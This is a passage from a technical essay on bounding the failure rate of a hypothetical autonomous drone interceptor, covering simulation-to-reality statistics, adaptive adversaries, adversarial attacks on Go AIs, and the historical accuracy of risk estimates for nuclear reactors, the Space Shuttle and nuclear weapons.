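Even when failures are common, the simulator helps only if its results track live results well enough. A refined version of the method estimates the best $\beta$ from the pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, this version beats live trials alone only if the correlation between simulated and live results exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. For 30 pairs, the threshold is a modest 0.19. However, if analysts use the same pairs to choose $\beta$ and to calculate the interval, the interval tends to be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, such intervals contained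 the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled examples alone. Badithela and colleagues saw a similar problem with the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues, whose coverage could get worse with more simulated runs.

The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) does not require pairs. For every possible failure rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets against $m$ before each live trial, using a collection of simulators to decide how much to stake. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. Analysts can therefore rule out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. The simulators affect only the stakes, so bad ones widen the interval but do not make it invalid. In tests on robots and synthetic data, the method narrowed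 the intervals by about 32% with up to 30 trials, and by 10% with up to ten.

### Thirty pairs that agree

Suppose that the interceptor's simulator and reality agree in all 30 paired trials, with no failure in either. Let $d$ be the probability that they disagree about whether an engagement ends in failure. The chance of 30 agreements in a row is $(1-d)^{30}$, which drops below 5% when $d$ exceeds 9.5%. With 95% confidence, the testers can therefore say only that

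$$d\le 1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus $d$, or 0.02% plus 9.5%. The simulator does not tighten the bound, because the 30 live trials without a failure give a bound of 9.5% on their own. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives the exact formula for this second bound, which covers any number of failures.

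No method could give a tighter bound without further assumptions. If the real interceptor failed in 9.4% of engagements for a reason that the simulator leaves out, all 30 pairs would still agree slightly more than 5% of the time. Any method that gave a bound below 9.4% after 30 agreements would then be wrong too often for 95% confidence.

The betting method has the same limit. A gambler who bets the maximum allowed against a failure rate $m$ multiplies their coins by $1/(1-m)$ after each trial without a failure. After 30 such trials, the gambler has at least 20 coins only if $m$ is at least 9.5%, however good the simulators are.

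Bounding $d$ at 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 pairs without a disagreement. Keeping the sum of $d$ and the simulated 2 in 10,000 within the ceiling takes 3,744 such pairs. The testers would do better to ignore the simulator and rely on live trials alone, which would require 2,995 without a failure. An interceptor with a real failure probability of 2 in 10,000 would have only a 55% chance of completing that many without a failure.

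Developers need even more trials if they choose among several versions of the software. Vincent and colleagues show that if developers calculate a 95% bound for each of 20 versions and keep the version with the lowest bound, their confidence in that bound can fall to 36%. To restore it to 95%, they would need nearly 6,000 trials of each version without a failure.

### Adding to the failure rate or multiplying it

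To get a tighter bound from a few trials, analysts have to assume something about the gap between simulation and reality. They can consider every distribution within some distance of the simulated one and report the highest failure probability in that set. This bound depends heavily on how they measure distance.

An additive assumption limits the total variation distance between the simulator and reality. If that distance is at most 0.01, no event's probability can be more than one percentage point higher in reality than in the simulator, so the interceptor's 2 in 10,000 could be as high as 1.02% in reality, about ten times the ceiling. Vincent and colleagues use such an assumption to make their bounds robust, and acknowledge that choosing the size of the gap "may be challenging".

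A multiplicative assumption limits the likelihood ratio. If no condition is more than five times as likely in reality as in the simulator, and the simulator correctly determines which conditions lead to failure, then the real failure rate is at most five times the simulated rate. This gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, exactly at the ceiling. Extra simulated runs would tighten this bound once sampling error is included, because the 95% interval from 100,000 runs extends to 3.1 in 10,000, and five times that is about 1.5 in 1,000.

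The table compares these assumptions with two intermediate ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the real distribution, and the chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under the simulated one. The limits in different rows are not equivalent, so the bounds are best compared across the two columns within each row.

| Assumed limit on the gap | Bound if the simulated rate is 2 in 10,000 | Bound if it is 2 in 100,000 |
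|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 102 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence at most 0.01 | 46 in 10,000 | 26 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.01 | 16 in 10,000 | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 5 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Cutting the simulated failure rate tenfold barely changes the additive bound but cuts the multiplicative bound tenfold. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. As an event becomes rarer, its worst-case probability shrinks under some measures of distance, though more slowly than the simulated probability, and approaches a fixed value under others.

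Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, reach a similar conclusion about small errors in a parameter. At the interceptor's threshold, each hundredth of a standard deviation of error in the simulator's average likeness score changes the failure probability by about 3.8%. A standard statistical inequality guarantees only that the change is below 71%, and this guarantee gets weaker as failures get rarer. The bound that Dupuis and colleagues derive from the behaviour of the likelihood ratio is 4.1%.

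### What evidence could support either assumption?

Testers can check an additive limit with paired trials. To establish a limit of 1% on the chance of disagreement, they need 299 pairs that all agree, which is expensive but possible. However, a 1% limit is useless to an owner with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and a strict enough limit requires the 3,744 pairs.

The multiplicative assumption is harder to justify, but some of the evidence for it is easy to collect. Cameras and weather records can show how often each kind of condition occurs at the airfield. If a type of bird appears in 1 of 10,000 simulated engagements, about 6,000 recorded encounters without one would show, with 95% confidence, that it is at most five times as common in reality. But analysts cannot do this for every combination of bird, light and wind, and the more finely they divide the conditions, the fewer recordings they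 have of each.

They can also make the assumption safer by adding unusual objects to the simulator, though only ones that someone has thought of. If they had put friendly quadcopters in 1 of every 1,000 simulated engagements, and the simulated interceptor had fired at a third of them, the simulated failure probability would have been 5.3 in 10,000. Five times that is 2.7 in 1,000, which is more than the real 1.9 in 1,000.

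The weak point is the other part of the assumption, that the simulator gets the outcome right under each condition. Testers can easily check the few conditions in which the simulator predicts a failure. But the dangerous errors are the failures it misses, which are among the 99.98% of engagements it classifies as safe. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those are really failures, testers would have to observe the real system in about 3,000 of them. The same observations would bound the real failure rate almost directly, with little need for the simulator.

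Playing recordings through the interceptor's real recognition software may be the most practical way to get that many observations. If 10,000 recordings representative of real traffic produced no false alarms, the testers could be 95% confident that the software's probability of a false alarm on such a recording is below about 3 in 10,000. They would then need the simulator mainly for what the recordings leave out, such as the interceptor's own movement.

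## How should an adversary who adapts be counted?

Recordings from the airfield show how the interceptor's software treats gulls and drones that behave as they did when recorded. An enemy who has studied the interceptor may behave differently. Enemy tactics affect the failure rate, as weather does, but an enemy can change tactics in response to the weapon and even to the estimate of how often it fails.

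### A countermeasure in 1% of the tests

Suppose the interceptor normally fails in 2 of 10,000 engagements, but in 3 of 100 when the enemy uses a particular countermeasure. If the enemy uses it in a share $q$ of engagements, the failure probability is

$$P_f(q)=(1-q)\times 0.0002+q\times 0.03$$

The testers think the countermeasure is rare and include it in 1% of their simulated engagements. The average failure probability is then about 5 in 10,000, half the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 runs they would see about 50 failures, which gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 6.6 in 10,000. The interceptor therefore seems to pass comfortably.

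An enemy who learns of the countermeasure can use it every time. The failure probability is then 3 in 100, thirty times the ceiling. Using it in only 2.7% of engagements would raise the failure probability to the ceiling. The 95% interval does not account for this because the testers chose the 1% themselves.

An enemy could raise the failure probability without a countermeasure. The interceptor fails more often at dusk, so sending drones only then could increase it from 2 to 11 in 10,000, just over the ceiling.

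### Neither chance nor a fixed fact

Uncertainty about the enemy's choice is often called strategic uncertainty. It differs from aleatory uncertainty because no stable distribution describes the choice, and from ordinary epistemic uncertainty because there may be no fixed fact to discover. The enemy may not have decided yet, and may decide differently after learning what the weapon's owner expects.

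Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the uncertainty about a conflict into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is about what happens once both sides have acted, and epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's aims, resources and beliefs. The paper adds "concept uncertainty", which is about how the opponent makes decisions. For example, the opponent might calculate the best reply to the interceptor, follow habit, or choose at random.

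Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two and thinks the bottom two too difficult will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. But an attacker who trusts the defender's judgement of which attack is most likely to succeed will choose the top-ranked one, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

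Past data can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent records of two types of attack by two groups of attackers:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. But B works better for both groups, and its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts to use it. If the new defences make everyone switch to B, the share of all attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to about 49%. An interceptor's owner could make the same mistake by concluding from a few clumsy attempts that a countermeasure does not work.

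### Can experts supply the probabilities?

The simplest option is to ask experts how likely each enemy action is and use their answers as weights. The US Department of Homeland Security did this in 2006 to assess the risk of terrorists releasing any of 28 biological agents. In 2008 the National Research Council advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the assessment's faults. One objection was that the probability of an adversary's action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The council considered probability suited to the task, but wanted analysts to derive the probabilities from a model of terrorists who observe American defences and pursue their own goals.

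Cox (2008) similarly warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the practice in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that all probabilities, for terrorism as for natural hazards, depend on what the assessor currently knows.

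Brown and Cox answered with an example. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare for one plan, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the defender prepares only for B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for covering both. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Covering both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, while preparing only for B still saves 540,000.

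In a letter, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

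Brown and Cox are right about the counterexample, but Ezell's doubt about scale is also reasonable. They disagree less than it seems, because Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. In their example, this modeling gives probabilities for the enemy's actions, 60% for plan B and 40% for plan A. The testers' 1% for the interceptor would be easier to defend if they had derived it from what the enemy knows and wants.

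Their reply also quotes an evaluation of a US defence project that forecasts international crises. Simple models that relied on recent events came close to the project's target of 80% accuracy but missed every outbreak and every end of conflict. A test mix copied from last year's engagements has the same weakness, because it stops being accurate when the enemy changes tactics.

### The worst case on a list

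Analysts can avoid guessing the enemy's choice by listing possible actions and reporting the failure probability under the worst one. They have to decide whether the enemy must choose before knowing the conditions. If $A$ is the set of listed actions, then

$$\max_{a\in A}P_f(a)\;\le\;\Pr\{\text{at least one action in }A\text{ would cause a failure}\}$$

The left side applies to an enemy who commits to one action in advance, and the right side to an enemy who sees the conditions first and always picks an action that works. Suppose one countermeasure causes failures in 3 of 100 engagements, all in fog, and another in 2 of 100, all in bright sun. An enemy who has to commit can cause failures in at most 3 of 100 engagements, while one who sees the conditions first can cause them in 5 of 100.

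*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure for models that predict a range of values. A prediction counts as a failure if any permitted disturbance would put the result outside the range. The bounds are distribution-free and are computed from the training data alone. Analysts can also check a model against stronger disturbances than its designers planned for. The method uses data to account for chance and assumes the worst case for the adversary, but its bounds hold only for the disturbances that the analysts specify.

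The result therefore depends on which enemy options are on the list. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the guaranteed value of a decision never rises as the enemy gets more options. Leaving out a real countermeasure can thus only make a weapon look safer, and including an impossible one can make a good weapon look useless.

### Modelling how the enemy decides

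Game theory predicts the enemy's action from the enemy's aims. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that does best against that reply. Suppose the interceptor's owner can choose between two versions of its software:

| Failures per 10,000 engagements | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 2 | 6 |
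| Countermeasure in 1% of engagements | 5 | 6 |
| Countermeasure in every engagement | 300 | 8 |

Version 1 has the lower failure rate in the testers' mix. But if the enemy responds with whatever causes the most failures, Version 2 is far better, and its failure rate stays below the ceiling.

This calculation assumes that the enemy wants the interceptor to fire at gulls and friendly drones. An enemy who mainly wants to bomb the airfield may prefer a tactic that gets drones past the interceptor, which doesn't count as a failure here. Banks and colleagues list broader objections to game theory. It usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs, which is unrealistic when both sides keep secrets. People often don't act as the theory prescribes, some games have several solutions with no clear way to choose between them, and assuming a ruthless opponent leads to expensive defences. Banks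 and colleagues favour a rival method but concede that none of these objections is decisive.

In their method, adversarial risk analysis, the analysts model the conflict from one side only. They describe the enemy's decision problem and put probability distributions on whatever they don't know about it. They simulate many possible enemies, find the best action for each, and use the share of simulated enemies who choose an action as its probability. They then choose their own best action given those probabilities.

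For example, suppose the interceptor's analysts think there is a 40% chance that the enemy knows about the countermeasure. They judge that its value to the enemy is between 0 and 10 units and its cost between 0 and 4, and use uniform distributions for both. The value exceeds the cost for 80% of the simulated enemies, so 32% of them know about the countermeasure and use it. The average failure probability is about 1 in 100. But the owner faces a single enemy, so it is more informative to report a 68% chance that the failure probability is 2 in 10,000 and a 32% chance that it is 3 in 100.

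The result depends heavily on the first guess, the chance that the enemy knows. Had the analysts put it at 3% instead of 40%, the average would have been below the ceiling. The enemy may also be trying to predict the owner, who is trying to predict the enemy, and each extra level of reasoning requires more guesses. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the analysts run out of information and then using an uninformative distribution, although such distributions are rarely as neutral as they look. Studies suggest that people seldom reason beyond the second level, which limits the problem somewhat.

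Researchers have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy, combat models and protection against drones. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) finds that a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency benefits from using the method, but the result comes from a designed experiment, not from real convoys. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment, finds the literature strong on theory but much less informative about how to put the main models into practice. So there is little evidence about which of these methods best predicts how real enemies behave.

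### Go programs that lost to a weak player

Experiments with the board game Go show how much an adaptive opponent can change a failure rate. KataGo, a publicly available program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it was set to play at a superhuman level, although they lost to human amateurs.

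*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had created the first by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of neural network.

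| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs did not all have the same time per move, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Even so, testing the first defence only against the original attack would have given an estimated failure rate of zero for a program that soon lost nine games in ten to a retrained attacker. The retraining took just 8% of the computing used for the defence.

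The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games at one setting but only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that any fixed attack was easy to stop, but attackers kept finding new ones, mostly variants of the original.

Like KataGo, an autonomous weapon with learned recognition software may perform extremely well on average but handle some rare situations badly, and an opponent can look for those situations. But the attackers in these experiments could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play huge numbers of games against it. An enemy could usually do neither without capturing an interceptor or obtaining its software. Weather and distance also limit how precisely an enemy can control the image a camera records. On the other hand, Go has fixed rules and few legal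 moves, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open settings. The percentages therefore don't transfer to weapons, but a test against past countermeasures is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against new ones.

### A budget with an expiry date

An uncertainty budget lists each source of uncertainty and how much it contributes. Countermeasures can have their own rows, each with its own failure bounds, instead of disappearing into an average. For the interceptor, it might look like this:

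| Situation | Evidence | Failure bounds, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | Simulation and live trials | 1 to 6 |
| Known countermeasure, original software | 6 failures in 200 trials | 110 to 640 |
| Known countermeasure, corrected software | No failures in 300 trials | 0 to 100 |
| Suspected countermeasure | None yet | 0 to 10,000 |

The third row shows how hard it is to prove that a correction works. After three hundred trials without a failure, the failure probability could still be ten times the ceiling, and the trials provide little evidence about variants of the countermeasure. The last row is worth including because it shows the owner what to test next. Readers can weight the rows by their own view of the enemy, or calculate how often the enemy could use a countermeasure before the average failure probability reaches the ceiling.

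Analysts can add rows to the budget by asking a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to win. The National Academies recommended such exercises for the bioterrorism assessment because they show how defenders would respond to each enemy action. The finished budget would help a real enemy, so the owner would have to restrict who sees it, which would make independent review harder.

No row can cover a countermeasure that nobody has thought of, so the whole estimate needs an expiry date. Suppose the enemy does not yet know the countermeasure that causes 3 failures in 100, and the analysts expect discovery to take two years on average, with the same chance every day. After about 20 days, the probability that the enemy has found it reaches 2.7%, and the average failure probability passes the ceiling. If discovery takes ten years on average, this happens after about 100 days. Both averages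 are guesses about the enemy, but they show that an estimate can expire long before the enemy is likely to have adapted.

Some events should end the estimate early, such as a software update, the interceptor's first use in combat, or the loss of one to the enemy. The National Research Council believed that a first bioterrorist attack would change every assumption in the department's model, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. A failure in service is also a warning. At a rate of 2 failures in 10,000 engagements, the chance of any failure in the first 100 is only 2%, but it is 95% if the enemy uses the countermeasure every time.

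## How wide have published ranges been, and did they hold the truth?

The bounds in an uncertainty budget are useful only if the real failure rate lies between them. Autonomous weapons have too short a record to check this, but nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have decades of operating records to compare with published estimates. The United States has kept its nuclear weapons in service since 1992 without detonating one, which makes them the closest precedent for a weapon judged largely by simulation.

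An early range for the Shuttle was badly wrong. The ranges for reactors may have been right, but half a century of operation has not been enough to tell. Nobody can check the ranges for nuclear weapons.

### Reactors: a range with a ratio of 25

In 1957, experts polled by the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around 1 in a million for each year a reactor runs. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

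The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to calculate the probability that a reactor's core would melt. Its analysts drew event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. They estimated how often a safety system fails by drawing fault trees, which work backwards from the failure to the valve faults, pump faults and human errors that could cause it. They then combined the probabilities along every path that ended with the core melting.

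The study estimated a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction, so the range ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000, a ratio of 25. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gave an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, which it thought the true value would almost certainly not exceed.

Almost none of this precision came from experience. The study cited nearly 2,000 reactor-years, mostly on military reactors, without an accident that affected the public, and concluded that such accidents happened less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. At 95% confidence, that record supports a limit of only one in 670. It also doesn't rule out melted cores, since a core can melt without harming anyone outside the plant. Commercial reactors of the type studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to rule out a melting probability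 of 1 in 70 per reactor-year.

### The 1978 review

Three years later, a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study. The panel supported the method but was certain that the error bands were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). It could not say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

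Their best example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into its core. The study's analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If all three fail 1% of the times that one does, they fail together once in a million. The analysts had no good grounds for choosing between these models, so they took the geometric mean, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

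Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The two models differed by a factor of a million, and the analysts hid that uncertainty by carrying a single number forward. Even the higher figure was not an upper bound. As with the interceptor's two safeguards, without knowing how the rods' failures are related, we can only be certain that the chance of them failing together is no higher than the failure rate of a single rod, 1 in 10,000.

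When data were this scarce, the panel preferred bounds to a single number, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. It thought the independent-rods model was too extreme to use as a lower bound.

Experience with whole shutdown systems gave another check. In 659 reactor-years, only one such system had been found inoperable, during a test in Germany. From this single failure, which is weak evidence, the commission's staff estimated a failure probability four to five times the study's, near the edge of a factor-of-5 band.

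Other errors made the study's risk estimates too high. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that applied to core melting, the true value would lie below the published range. Although the same reply defended the reactors, it also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported the panel's main criticism. A later comparison with operating experience, *WASH-1400* (1981), concluded that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

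The study did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but Lewis and colleagues found that people had used it to do so. After the review, the commission announced that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for overall risk, according to the campaign group WISE International. The commission did not abandon the method, which the panel had recommended using more widely.

### What the reactors did next

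In March 1979, about six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If US commercial reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one melted core would have been 2.5% at the study's central estimate and 12% at the top of its range. The accident was therefore a reason to suspect that the central estimate was too low, but it did not refute the range.

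US power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700 per reactor-year. The top of this interval is about 220 times the bottom, and the entire 1975 range fits inside it. The estimate from experience is still too imprecise to show whether the 1975 range was right.

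About 15 years after the first reactor study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed five plants in a project known as NUREG-1150. For each plant, the reported 95th percentile was between 10 and 100 times the 5th, according to the commission's *Perspectives and Uses*. Better computers and more experience had not produced consistently narrower ranges.

The 1975 study had also covered two of the plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. Both plants' central estimates fell, but the old and new ranges still overlapped considerably. At Surry, analysts now knew that seals on the cooling pumps could fail, which raised their estimate for small leaks tenfold. But the owner had connected the safety systems of the site's two reactors so that each could support the other, and this more than offset the increase. Because the plant had changed, its lower estimate does not show that the 1975 estimate was too high.

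For a third plant, Grand Gulf, the central estimate was about 1 in a million, and the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The commission advised caution with any figure below 1 in 100,000, because the study had left out some kinds of accident. The same caution applies to simulated weapons, because as the calculated failure rate falls, failures missing from the model make up a larger share of the real rate.

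The 1975 study concluded that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because US plants were designed to withstand them. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced about earthquakes and fires. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Neighbouring reactors can fail from the same cause, as these did, so counting reactor-years can exaggerate the evidence, although the accident does not test the figures for American plants.

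Different analysts can also reach different answers for similar machines. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that published risk estimates for nearly identical reactors differed by up to about 13 times before recalculation. An advisory committee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that the group had seen only summaries of the assessments (the commission's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*"). That is a fair objection to explanations of the differences, but the published estimates did differ.

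### The Space Shuttle: a range that missed

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA officials regularly put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 flights, as The New York Times (2005) reported. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

Formal studies disagreed as well. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list the main ones:

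| Year | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar to 1995, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after the second accident | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

NASA kept flying the Shuttle until 2011, pausing after each of its two fatal accidents. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003. In total, two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

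The 1982 range spanned only a factor of 10, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per flight, and it was far too optimistic. Even at the upper end, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 0.8%. The 1983 estimate relied more on past failures and came closest to the early record. One close match does not prove that its method was better, but it meant NASA had a warning three years before the Challenger accident.

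The 1995 *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* used fault trees to divide the risk among the vehicle's parts. Benjamin and colleagues note that it covered ascent, re-entry and landing, but only for the propulsion and three of the orbiter's own systems. Leaving out parts of a system lowers the estimated total risk by an amount that can't be determined from the estimate itself.

### Recalculating the risk of the first flight

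In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) later used NASA's full risk model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. The model included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights and both accidents. The estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12, 83 times the upper end of the 1982 range. Even a range from the managers' 1 in 100,000 to the engineers' 1 in 100 would not have included that estimate.

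The 1 in 12 figure comes from a model rather than an observed frequency, and someone who knows which parts failed can easily make the failures look likely. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing them all safely, as it did. This doesn't refute the figure, but it suggests some caution in using it.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those early flights. It then fell in steps, mostly after engineers had learned from accidents what to fix. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. Later, to comply with a rule against Freon, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank. More foam broke off and hit the orbiter, which raised the total risk by about 80%, and a piece eventually punctured Columbia's wing.

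NASA had meanwhile lowered its risk estimates. Repairs after Columbia reduced the risk by about 35%, to between 1 in 90 and 1 in 61 by the assessments of the time. This implies a risk of roughly 1 in 60 to 1 in 40 just before the accident, four to six times the 1998 estimate.

Benjamin and colleagues also removed the lessons of both accidents from the model, to see what a thorough assessment could have found at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. The missing risk came from two dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated, namely that the booster's rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Earlier successes had made people overconfident, and nobody had validated the model of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions.

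New rockets show a similar pattern. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk, especially for a new system. An error as large as the Shuttle's factor of 5 would use up the whole margin between the airfield interceptor's simulated failure rate and the ceiling.

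*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gave a much narrower NASA range for the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. The mean was 1 in 85, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 123 and a 95th of 1 in 59. The actual record at that point, two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, fell inside this range. But the analysts already knew about both losses, so the agreement does not test how well they could predict.

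### Nuclear weapons: margin divided by uncertainty

The US weapons laboratories cannot check their estimates against new nuclear explosions, so they rely on computer models, records of more than 1,000 past explosive tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They summarise the results with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

The method compares how well a weapon should perform with the least that would be good enough. For example, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin $M$ is the predicted energy minus the minimum required, and $U$ is the uncertainty in that difference. Analysts then calculate

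$$\text{confidence ratio}=\frac{M}{U}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the uncertainty could use up the whole margin. A ratio well above 1 is reassuring, as long as $U$ is large enough. The ratio suits a weapon that nobody can test to failure, because analysts do not have to estimate a tiny failure probability from the tail of a distribution.

But the ratio depends on how analysts combine chance and ignorance in $U$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted energy exceeds the minimum by 6 units. Individual weapons vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so the analysts allow three standard deviations, or 3 units. The computer model may also be wrong by up to 4 units, in the same direction for every weapon.

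If the analysts treat both allowances as independent random errors, $U$ is the square root of $3^2+4^2$, which is 5. The ratio is then 1.2, and the weapon passes. If they instead add the two allowances, because the model's error may well be at its limit, $U$ is 7 and the ratio is 0.86, so the weapon fails on the same evidence.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is more informative than either ratio. If the model is exactly right, the average weapon is 6 standard deviations above the minimum, and about one weapon in a billion would fail. If the model is too optimistic by 4 units, the average weapon is only 2 standard deviations above the minimum, and 2.3% would fail. An owner could then see that a better check of the model could help far more than inspecting more weapons.

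The United States has kept its nuclear weapons in service based on such assessments, but no explosion has shown whether the values of $U$ were large enough. The old tests become less relevant as components age and engineers replace them. Simulations of missile defence and ship self-defence can at least be compared with a few live firings.

In other ways, a nuclear weapon is easier to assess than an autonomous one. The physics inside a warhead does not change when an enemy studies it, and a warhead does not have to tell a gull from a drone. But the owner of an autonomous interceptor can run live trials. The lack of a known failure in the nuclear stockpile is therefore weak support for judging an autonomous weapon by simulation alone.

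### How many ranges would it take?

A set of ranges is well calibrated if the ranges contain the truth as often as their authors claim, for example nine times in ten for 90% ranges. The table shows how surprising each record would be if the true rate were at the pessimistic end of the published range.

| Range | Highest rate divided by lowest | Record | Chance of a record at least this bad at the highest rate |
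|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1975 | 25 | 1 melted core in about 4,000 reactor-years | 63% |
| Shuttle, 1982 | 10 | 2 losses in 135 flights | 0.8% |
| Shuttle, 2009 | 2.1 | The same 2 losses | 67%, but the analysts knew of both |

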